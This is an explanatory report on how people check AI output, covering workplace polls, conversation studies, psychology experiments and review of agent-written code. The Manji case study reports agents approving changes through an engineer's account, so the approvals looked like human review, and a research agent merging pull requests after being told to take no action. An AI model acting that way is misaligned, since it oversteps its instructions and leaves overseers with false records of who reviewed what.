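### Why do commercial polls disagree?

Companies have commissioned many polls about checking, with results ranging from 24% to 99%. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports that only 24% of 2,000 UK workers polled for the training company O'Reilly verify an AI's answer before proceeding. But Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a poll of 1,000 business decision-makers in which 99% spend at least some time each week checking AI output.

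Such different figures could describe the same behaviour. Imagine a workplace of 100 people, of whom 40 don't use AI. Among the 60 who do, 15 check every output, 20 check most outputs, 15 check only when something looks wrong, and 10 never check. If everyone answers honestly, the result depends on the question and on whom the pollster counts:

| Question | Who counts | Answering yes |
|---|---|---|
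| Do you ever check AI output? | AI users | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Do you check it every time? | AI users | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Have you ever used it without checking? | AI users | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Do you check most or all of it? | All workers | 35 of 100 (35%) |

**Question wording** explains much of the disagreement. Someone who takes a single quick look each week counts towards the 99%, whereas workers probably took O'Reilly's question to be about a regular habit. Even identical figures can measure different things. In a poll by the software company Workday, 77% of daily AI users said they review AI work at least as carefully as human work, according to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*. Someone who barely reads colleagues' work could truthfully say this and barely read AI work either. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026) also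 reports 77%, but for workers who review *a coworker's* work more carefully when they know AI was involved. They may be less strict with their own AI drafts.

Survey results also depend on whether people are given answers to choose from. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a December 2025 poll of 1,012 US workers by a résumé-building company, 40% chose "every time" from a list of how often they review AI output. When Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words, only 13% said "always". The two samples differ, but it is also easier to choose a flattering answer from a list than to think of one unprompted.

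It is often unclear **who a poll's percentages cover**. In Resume Now's poll, 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% usually trust it as it is. These answers add up to 100%, yet only 40% of the sample said they had used AI for work. If everyone answered, many were describing what they imagine they would do. The 40% who said they had used AI for work is also inconsistent with the 52% who said it plays some role in their typical working week.

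The same problem makes international comparisons difficult. The accounting firm EY surveyed more than 15,000 people in 15 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports that 31% of respondents worldwide and 24% in the US review AI-generated texts, images or translations. In the US, 14% edit them, whereas workers in Epoch's survey made at least small changes to most outputs. EY's figures may be lower because they include many people who rarely or never use AI. Review rates in China and India (both 40%) may also be high partly because more people there use AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that regular use was more common in emerging economies (80%) than in advanced ones (58%).

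**The sample** can overrepresent AI enthusiasts or cautious professions. Founder Reports recruited workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 89% of them had used AI for work. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. The definitions differ slightly, but Founder Reports probably reached an unusually large share of AI users.

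Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a poll of just over 400 engineering professionals and students, in which nearly nine in ten verify AI outputs before relying on them. Mistakes in engineering can have legal and safety consequences, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary office work. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had briefly tried a tool for reviewing academic literature. The tool made users approve each stage before it continued, and 22 of the 63 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

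**Sponsors** usually choose the questions and the headline. O'Reilly sells training, and its spokesperson concluded that workers need more training. Workday sells AI products, and an executive there used its findings to criticise tools that leave users to check every answer. The same workforce can yield both alarming and reassuring figures, so neither company needed to invent data to support its message. Google also sells AI, so Kelley and colleagues have a possible conflict of interest, but they explain how they recruited people and sorted the answers. Epoch has published its questionnaire and data.

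Despite these problems, the polls roughly agree on how many people admit to checking little. In Resume Now's poll, 18% usually trust the output and 17% review it only when something seems off, for a total of 35%. TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* describes a commercial poll by Use.AI of 8,316 adults who use AI at work, in which 34% forward AI-assisted work without checking it. Kelley and colleagues report a lower figure, with 24% checking rarely or never. The questions aren't equivalent, but a reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a third of AI users *say* they do little checking. The real share may well be higher, because people have more reason to overstate how much they check than to understate it.

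The Use.AI poll also found that 58% had no rules at work for checking AI-assisted material. Many of these workers presumably decide for themselves what counts as a check.

### How often do people check facts in a conversation?

For a rate based on behaviour instead of self-description, the best source is the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic's study of 9,830 conversations with Claude. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact" such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users who received one were less likely to evaluate Claude's work in the conversation:

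| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Noted missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |

Users checked facts about 40% less often when they received an artifact, a fall of 3.7 percentage points. With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

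The cause of the gap is harder to establish. One of Anthropic's explanations is that users check artifacts outside the conversation. This is especially plausible for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking questions about it. It is less plausible for a report full of factual claims, although a user could still verify those in a browser. Separate figures for code and documents would help show how much of the gap is due to outside checks.

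Better instructions may also explain some of the 5.2-point drop in how often users noted missing context. When users wanted an artifact, 64% clarified their goal, compared with 49% in other conversations, and 43% specified a format, compared with 28%. Claude may have had more of the context it needed from the start, which would have left users less to point out later.

Anthropic used a Claude model to classify the conversations and recorded each behaviour only as present or absent, so a user who questioned one date counts the same as one who checked every claim. The results were similar across days of the week and six languages, which suggests that the classifier was consistent, but not necessarily accurate. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it missed people who ask one question, copy the answer and leave. The share of *all* conversations in which people visibly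 check facts is therefore probably below 8.7%.

Users who refined Claude's work over several messages were much more likely than those who didn't to question its reasoning (17.9% compared with 3.2%) and to note missing context (22.8% compared with 5.7%). Anthropic sensibly recommends treating the first response as a starting point, but these figures don't show that doing so makes people more critical. A longer conversation gives them more chances to object, and an objection often leads to a revision.

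The 8.7% is compatible with the 75% of people who told Kelley and colleagues that they check at least sometimes, because someone who checks facts in one conversation out of ten does check sometimes. The most common method in that survey was to consult another source, which shows up in the chat only if the user comes back to discuss what they found. The 8.7% is therefore probably well below the share of conversations in which people check facts by any means, and the 75% gives little information about how often each person checks. To find out what share of AI answers people check, researchers would need to follow the same answers from the chat through any web searches to the finished work.

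## Why do people skip checks, and why do they miss errors when they look?

People usually skip a check because they have decided, at least loosely, that it isn't worth the trouble. Those who check and still miss an error may already be trying hard, so telling them to check won't help much.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A check prevents a loss only if the output contains an error and the person notices it. On average, the gain from checking is therefore:

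error rate × catch rate × loss borne

The loss borne is the harm an uncaught error would do to the person deciding whether to check, including embarrassment and lost time. Checking is worthwhile when the gain outweighs the time and effort it takes.

Suppose 2% of an AI's drafts contain a serious error, a careful reader notices half of these errors, and each one missed costs a business £2,000. A check is then worth 2% × 50% × £2,000 = £20 to the business. If it takes £5 worth of time and effort, the business should want someone to check every draft. But employees rarely bear the whole cost of a mistake. An employee who bears a tenth of it gains only £2 from the same check, and has no selfish reason to put £5 worth of time and effort into it.

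| | Business | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Loss borne per escaped error | £2,000 | £200 |
| Gain from one check | £20 | £2 |
| Checking cost | £5 | £5 |
| Checking pays if the error rate is above | 0.5% | 5% |

At any error rate between 0.5% and 5%, the business wants a check that the employee would rather skip.

Changing the other numbers can also change the decision. A business owner who wrongly believes that only 0.2% of drafts contain errors will estimate the gain from checking at £2 instead of £20. An owner who could spot only one error in ten would gain £4, so people who are bad at finding errors have less reason to look for them. If links to the sources cut the cost of checking to £1, even the employee who bears a tenth of the loss should check.

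### Do people respond to these costs and benefits?

People may weigh the effort of checking against the reward without noticing. Behavioural economists had used this idea to explain mental effort in general. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applied it to AI advice and tested it in five studies with 731 people.

Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In most of the studies, participants received $4 however well they did.

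The effort needed to check the AI's suggestions clearly affected how often people accepted wrong ones. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which are easier to solve. In the largest mazes, overreliance fell when the AI also highlighted its route, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze. Highlighting made no clear difference in the small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help.

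The form of the explanation also affected how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Participants who got the route in words ("left, up, right…") had to trace it through the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The 15 people who saw a route that turned blue wherever it went through a wall accepted no wrong suggestions.

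In another study, 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They relied less on wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

These results help explain why earlier experiments often found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. An AI's explanation doesn't make checking easier if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task. But explanations were unusually easy to check in the mazes, because every wrong route visibly went through a wall. An AI's argument for a wrong legal conclusion may contain no such obvious flaw, and a reader could follow every step without finding the mistake.

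### How does confidence affect checking?

People rarely know how often an AI makes errors or what share of those errors they catch, so they have to rely on impressions of both. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about these impressions and collected 936 examples of how they had used generative AI at work. Campus Technology's *Study: Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that people with more confidence in the AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to apply more, including verifying and refining its responses.

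Both findings fit the cost-benefit account. People who trust the AI expect few errors and so little benefit from checking, while people who trust their own skills expect checking to catch more errors and take less time.

However, these are correlations between things people said about themselves. Workers may trust AI most on easy tasks, where less critical thinking is appropriate. People who feel sure of their skills may also overstate how critically they think. An overconfident expert might also check often and still miss many errors.

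### How much time do people spend fixing AI output?

Surveys of "rework" give a rough idea of how much time people spend dealing with bad AI output. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) describes a poll by Zapier, a company that sells automation software, of more than 1,100 US business users of AI. The average worker spent more than half a workday each week fixing AI mistakes. Of those polled, 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35% spent five or more. Even so, 92% said AI made them more productive.

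Rework time is a poor measure of checking, since a worker who forwards everything unread spends none. This may partly explain why, in the same poll, workers with AI training spent more time fixing output than untrained workers, yet were more likely to say AI made them more productive (94% versus 69%; CIO Dive, 2026). Zapier's explanation is that trained workers use AI more often and for more important work. Training may also have taught them to notice more mistakes.

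Zapier reports that 74% of respondents had experienced at least one bad consequence of low-quality AI output, such as a customer complaint or a missed deadline. Among people who spent at least five hours a week on fixes, 21% reported lost revenue, clients or deals, compared with 9% of those who spent less. Heavy AI users probably have more errors to fix and more losses, so the figures don't mean that fixing errors fails to prevent losses. Zapier also has a reason to emphasise the problem, because it sells orchestration tools. In ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, a Zapier engineer recommends training, context and "orchestration tools".

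Workday has also publicised the time lost to rework, which the BetaNews headline about its poll put at almost 40% of the time that AI saves. Brenner writes in *The Hidden Cost of Disconnected AI* that, in a separate Workday survey, one in five employees loses at least a day a week to copying, pasting and translating AI's work between tools and departments. None of that time is spent checking whether the output is right. Workday sells AI products, so it benefits if employers blame disconnected tools.

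### Why do people miss errors in work they read?

Psychologists studied how people overlook things in plain sight long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments used simple displays or short statements, so they are better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is when someone reads an AI draft.

**Attention falls over time.** In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Someone who approves routine AI summaries all afternoon is in a similar position, although reading is less monotonous than watching a dial. Software developers face the same problem in long sessions with coding agents.

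**People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.** Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and give up the search sooner. If the same happens with text, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, even if they still open every draft.

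**A draft anchors the reader.** Once people have seen an answer, their own judgment tends to stay close to it. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house and estimate its value. The agents all got the same information except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. Their valuations moved by about 41% of the difference between the highest and lowest asking prices, though most denied that the price had influenced them. An accountant who sees an AI's estimate before making their own could be influenced in the same way and still believe they had judged independently.

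**People find it hard to judge work they did not produce.** An author knows which figure was a guess and which source they only skimmed. A checker who sees just the finished text has to work this out or redo the work. In the maze example, a person who saw only the suggested exit had to solve the whole maze to test it, while one who saw the route could check whether it crossed a wall. Fresh readers do have some advantages, such as spotting typos that writers often overlook because they know what their text should say. But they are less able to notice that a summary left out an important paragraph, because that requires knowing the original.

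**Text that is easy to read can seem more true.** In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when the colour made it easy to read. An AI's clear writing might have a similar effect.

### What happened when consultants used AI on the wrong task?

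*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, which involved tasks that suited the AI. Those who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers than those who did not.

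The other 373 consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions and all the material.

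| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants had good reasons to try. The firm told supervisors about the top 20% of performers, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus. Nobody had to use the AI's answer, but access to the AI made the consultants more likely to be wrong on the kind of problem their employer uses to screen job applicants.

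The consultants who received the training, which used videos and documents to teach them how to write good prompts, did worst of all. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Still, the result suggests that learning to use AI well and learning to check it are separate skills.

The graders were other consultants and business students who did not know the right answer. They rated AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive even when they were wrong. A manager reviewing the work would therefore have had more trouble spotting a bad recommendation from its style. The graders judged only how well people argued, so it is unclear whether they also found the wrong answers more believable.

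Most of the consultants who had AI still got the right answer, so they did not all accept whatever it wrote. The experiment also can't show how often AI misleads consultants in general, because it used a single problem chosen for its difficulty. It is out of date as a test of what AI can do, since models have improved greatly since 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may bring a task within AI's abilities. It is still useful as evidence of what skilled people do when an AI is confidently wrong.

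### What is "cognitive surrender"?

In a later set of experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) made the AI give wrong answers on purpose, so its errors did not depend on the limits of a particular model. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three studies that, together with a small online sample, included 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator.

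Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

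In the first study, 238 people had access to AI and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the harm the AI did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The better measure is the 14-point drop in correct answers, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with it. This includes questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If its presence made no difference to those, the drop was about 27 points on the questions where people did consult it.

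Having the AI also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident, and people who can't tell that advice is bad have no reason to start checking it.

The second study, with 485 participants, gave some people only 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy with or without AI. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice answered 20% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 12% with the 30-second limit. There was no clear evidence that the limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

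In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

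The cost-benefit account predicts this, since the payment raised the cost of a mistake and the feedback showed people that the AI was often wrong. The study can't separate the two effects, because the same people got both the payment and the feedback. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but in the second study the scores did not predict whether people followed the AI.

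"Surrender" is a strong word for what the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave compared people's answers with the AI's, and this comparison can't distinguish people who gave in to the AI from people who had already reached the same answer.

Following the AI was also reasonable on average. In the first study, people got about 51% of the questions right overall with AI, compared with 46% without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. If they had used it the same way at other error rates, they would have benefited as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal.

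### Does better AI make people check worse?

The best-known evidence that it does is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper about recruiters. It starts with a mathematical model in which a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either act on it or investigate further at a cost C, where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if the assessment leaves enough doubt, with the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C.

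Suppose C is 0.2. A recruiter who is 85% sure about a candidate after seeing the AI's assessment will act on it without investigating, because certainty is worth only another 0.15, which is less than C. They will be wrong 15% of the time. With a useless AI, the recruiter would have investigated and found the right answer, and a perfect AI would also have led them to it. In this model, then, people make their worst decisions when the AI is accurate enough that they follow it without investigating, but is still sometimes wrong.

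In the model, anyone who makes the effort finds the truth. To study real people, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates with strong maths skills, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known.

Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was, and they could practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between the groups.

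| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one, but their decisions were correct only 1 percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They did better by a wider margin on a 10-point scale that also counted their confidence in each decision, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

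The times in the study show little sign that good AI makes people lazy, though the study is often cited as proof that it does. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Only the group with the 75% AI stood out, spending ten seconds longer than people working alone. Recruiters without AI got 71% right in the first half of the applications that counted and 74% in the second, so tiredness was probably not a major problem in an hour of varied work.

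*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a blog post about the study, makes the more basic objection that recruiters would have done better on this task by giving it less attention. Recruiters who accepted everything from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, but those who used their own judgment were right only 74%. They rejected its advice in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%, so many of their corrections must have introduced errors.

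Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. The recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the AI's accuracy did. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe its faults more frankly.

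There is reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is better, and the luggage-style searches suggest that they also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors go unnoticed, as in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts. In 1,000 of the cluttered images, people would miss about 35 of 500 tools when tools were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare.

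When people stop checking AI output, the harm this can do depends on what share of the errors they used to catch. If they caught 30%, a new model that makes 30% fewer errors fully makes up for the lost checking. If they caught 90%, the new model has to make 90% fewer. Better AI is therefore most likely to lead to more uncaught errors where careful experts had been catching nearly all of them.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

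People who check less as AI improves may be acting sensibly. If one internal email in 1,000 contains an error that would cost £20, and a reader would notice half of such errors, checking an email is worth one penny. At the same rates, checking a contract where a mistake would cost £100,000 is worth £50. Someone who reads the contract and skips the email is using their time well, and requiring them to check both equally would probably make them less careful with the contract.

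This defence is weaker when somebody else bears the loss. An employee who pays a tenth of the cost of a mistake acts rationally by skipping a £5 check worth £20 to the business, but the business and its clients are still worse off.

Deciding well whether to skip checks also depends on knowing the error rate. A person who has stopped checking finds no errors, whether the AI makes one mistake in 10,000 drafts or one in 20. An occasional check can therefore be worth doing even when it is unlikely to find an error, because it shows whether skipping the rest still makes sense.

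## How do software developers check AI-written code and the actions of coding agents?

Developers who use coding agents need to check both the code and the agent's actions. While it works, an agent may run commands, open files, install packages and connect to other services. Developers can read the code before it goes into use. They can also require the agent to ask permission before certain steps, then approve or refuse each request.

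Reading an agent's code doesn't replace checking its actions, because a command that deletes a folder or sends a file of passwords to an outside server may leave no trace in the finished code. A reviewer can come back to code later, but a developer who gets a permission request has to predict the effects of a step that hasn't happened yet, usually in the middle of other work.

Software is a good field for studying checking because so much of the checking is recorded. Most teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before merging it. GitHub, the largest site that hosts repositories, logs who commented, who approved and when.

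### Do people review the code that agents write?

Developers often leave no record of having reviewed code written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and other AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human review.

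This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. People can read a pull request and merge it without leaving a comment, and the developer who set the agent to work may have read the code before proposing it. Repositories also differ in how much review anything gets. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, human reviewers took part about equally often:

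| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents reviewed it | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The comparison gives little reason to think that reviewers ignore code because an agent wrote it, but it covers fewer than a third of the agent-written pull requests. In the other repositories, people visibly took part in only about 10% of agent-written pull requests, and there is no human-written work to compare them with.

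In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Most of the remaining comments fall into a broad category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). A recorded comment therefore doesn't prove that anyone read the code, and someone may have read it without commenting.

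*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author gave it a formal review. The analysis covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

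People who run fleets of agents had the lowest rates of human review. Human reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. The most likely explanation is that someone with many agents can propose far more code than before, while their colleagues can still read only about as much as they used to.

### What do reviewers want to see before they approve?

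Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code discuss it slightly more than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations between a human reviewer and the code's author averaged 1.76 rounds when the author was human and 11.8% more, or about a fifth of a round, when the author was an AI. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely, that the code had more faults, or that the agent misunderstood the first comment and the reviewer had to repeat it.

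Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about how they judge human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most of them had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
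| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If one part stays uncertain, block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If one part stays uncertain, approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

More reviewers said they run or inspect the tests to verify difficult logic when the code is AI-written (65%, compared with 52% for human-written code), yet fewer accept passing tests as enough. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This caution is reasonable because an agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If it misunderstands the task, the tests can contain the same mistake as the code and still pass.

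Reviewers of AI-written code also have no human author to question. When the logic of human-written code is difficult, 71% ask for clarification and 53% sometimes simply trust the author's reasoning. With AI-written code, 50% ask the person who prompted the AI, who may not know the answer, and 15% trust the output if the tests pass. About a fifth rewrite part of the logic to see whether they get the same result, nearly twice as many as for human-written code. Rewriting is a thorough check, but it takes up much of the time the agent saved.

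These are descriptions of good practice by people who may not always follow it, and asking people to compare human and AI code can encourage them to describe a difference. Experimental results are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who randomly labelled code revisions as human or AI work and asked 385 developers whether to accept them. The label had no clear effect. In a laboratory study of 28 people, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), those who knew that an AI had written the code did better at validating and repairing it. Finding and fixing a bug takes longer engagement than accepting or rejecting a revision, so the larger experiment is the better guide to approval decisions.

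Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This matters for agents, which can change many files at once. Even a reviewer who generally distrusts AI may approve a long, tidy but wrong change because it is too hard to follow.

Some reviewers avoid the problem by declining to review the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, used the same survey to ask when an AI-written pull request is worth reviewing. Few respondents would reject one just because an AI wrote it. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the contributor saves time by leaving the reviewer to explain and check the code.

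Some open-source projects have begun to write rules for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. If contributors comply with that requirement, at least one person has looked at the code before a reviewer sees it.

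### What does an approval prove?

Companies and auditors often treat an approval on GitHub as evidence that a second person examined the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how this assumption can be wrong. Manji is the technical lead and one of three engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. All three use coding agents.

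The company required every change to its main code to pass a set of tests and get approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule. But in 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also showed signs that an agent had worked on it. GitHub displayed these approvals as ordinary reviews by a colleague.

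Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes personally and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Neither Manji nor GitHub kept a record of who made each decision, so nobody can now tell how many changes a person examined.

The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts. One of the engineers told Manji that agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks what the agents found, decides whether to approve, and reads the text that will appear under their name. This is a real check, but mostly of the problems the agents found, so a fault they missed is likely to get past the engineer too.

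Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the official run. Reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automatic tests had already shown.

The same engineer approved two changes on the written condition that someone first fix a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix.

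Written instructions to the agents were no more dependable. In August, Manji explicitly told a research agent to report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections to agents' behaviour. Technical controls enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text for later agents to read.

The study covers one small company, and the company's technical lead wrote it about their own work, so the 27% can't be applied to other firms. But any firm whose agents use employees' accounts could have the same gap, and would find nothing unusual in its records. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people give the approvals that count.

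### How much time does checking take?

Early studies of AI coding tools measured how long programmers spent checking suggestions. In one by Mozannar and colleagues, cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026), 21 programmers used GitHub Copilot and then labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions, sometimes after they had already accepted them.

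*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers worked on real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them faster. People who misjudge their total time this badly may also misjudge how much of it they spend checking AI output, so surveys that ask about checking time may be unreliable.

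Both results are now out of date. Copilot suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject, whereas current agents can work through a whole task alone, and models have improved greatly since early 2025. A programmer who once checked a few lines at a time may now have to understand changes across a dozen files.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. The activity most often rated this demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%). About half said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

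Many developers had stopped trying to read everything. Some 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long. And 46% worried about having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer seemed their own.

### Do careful code reviewers also check what agents do?

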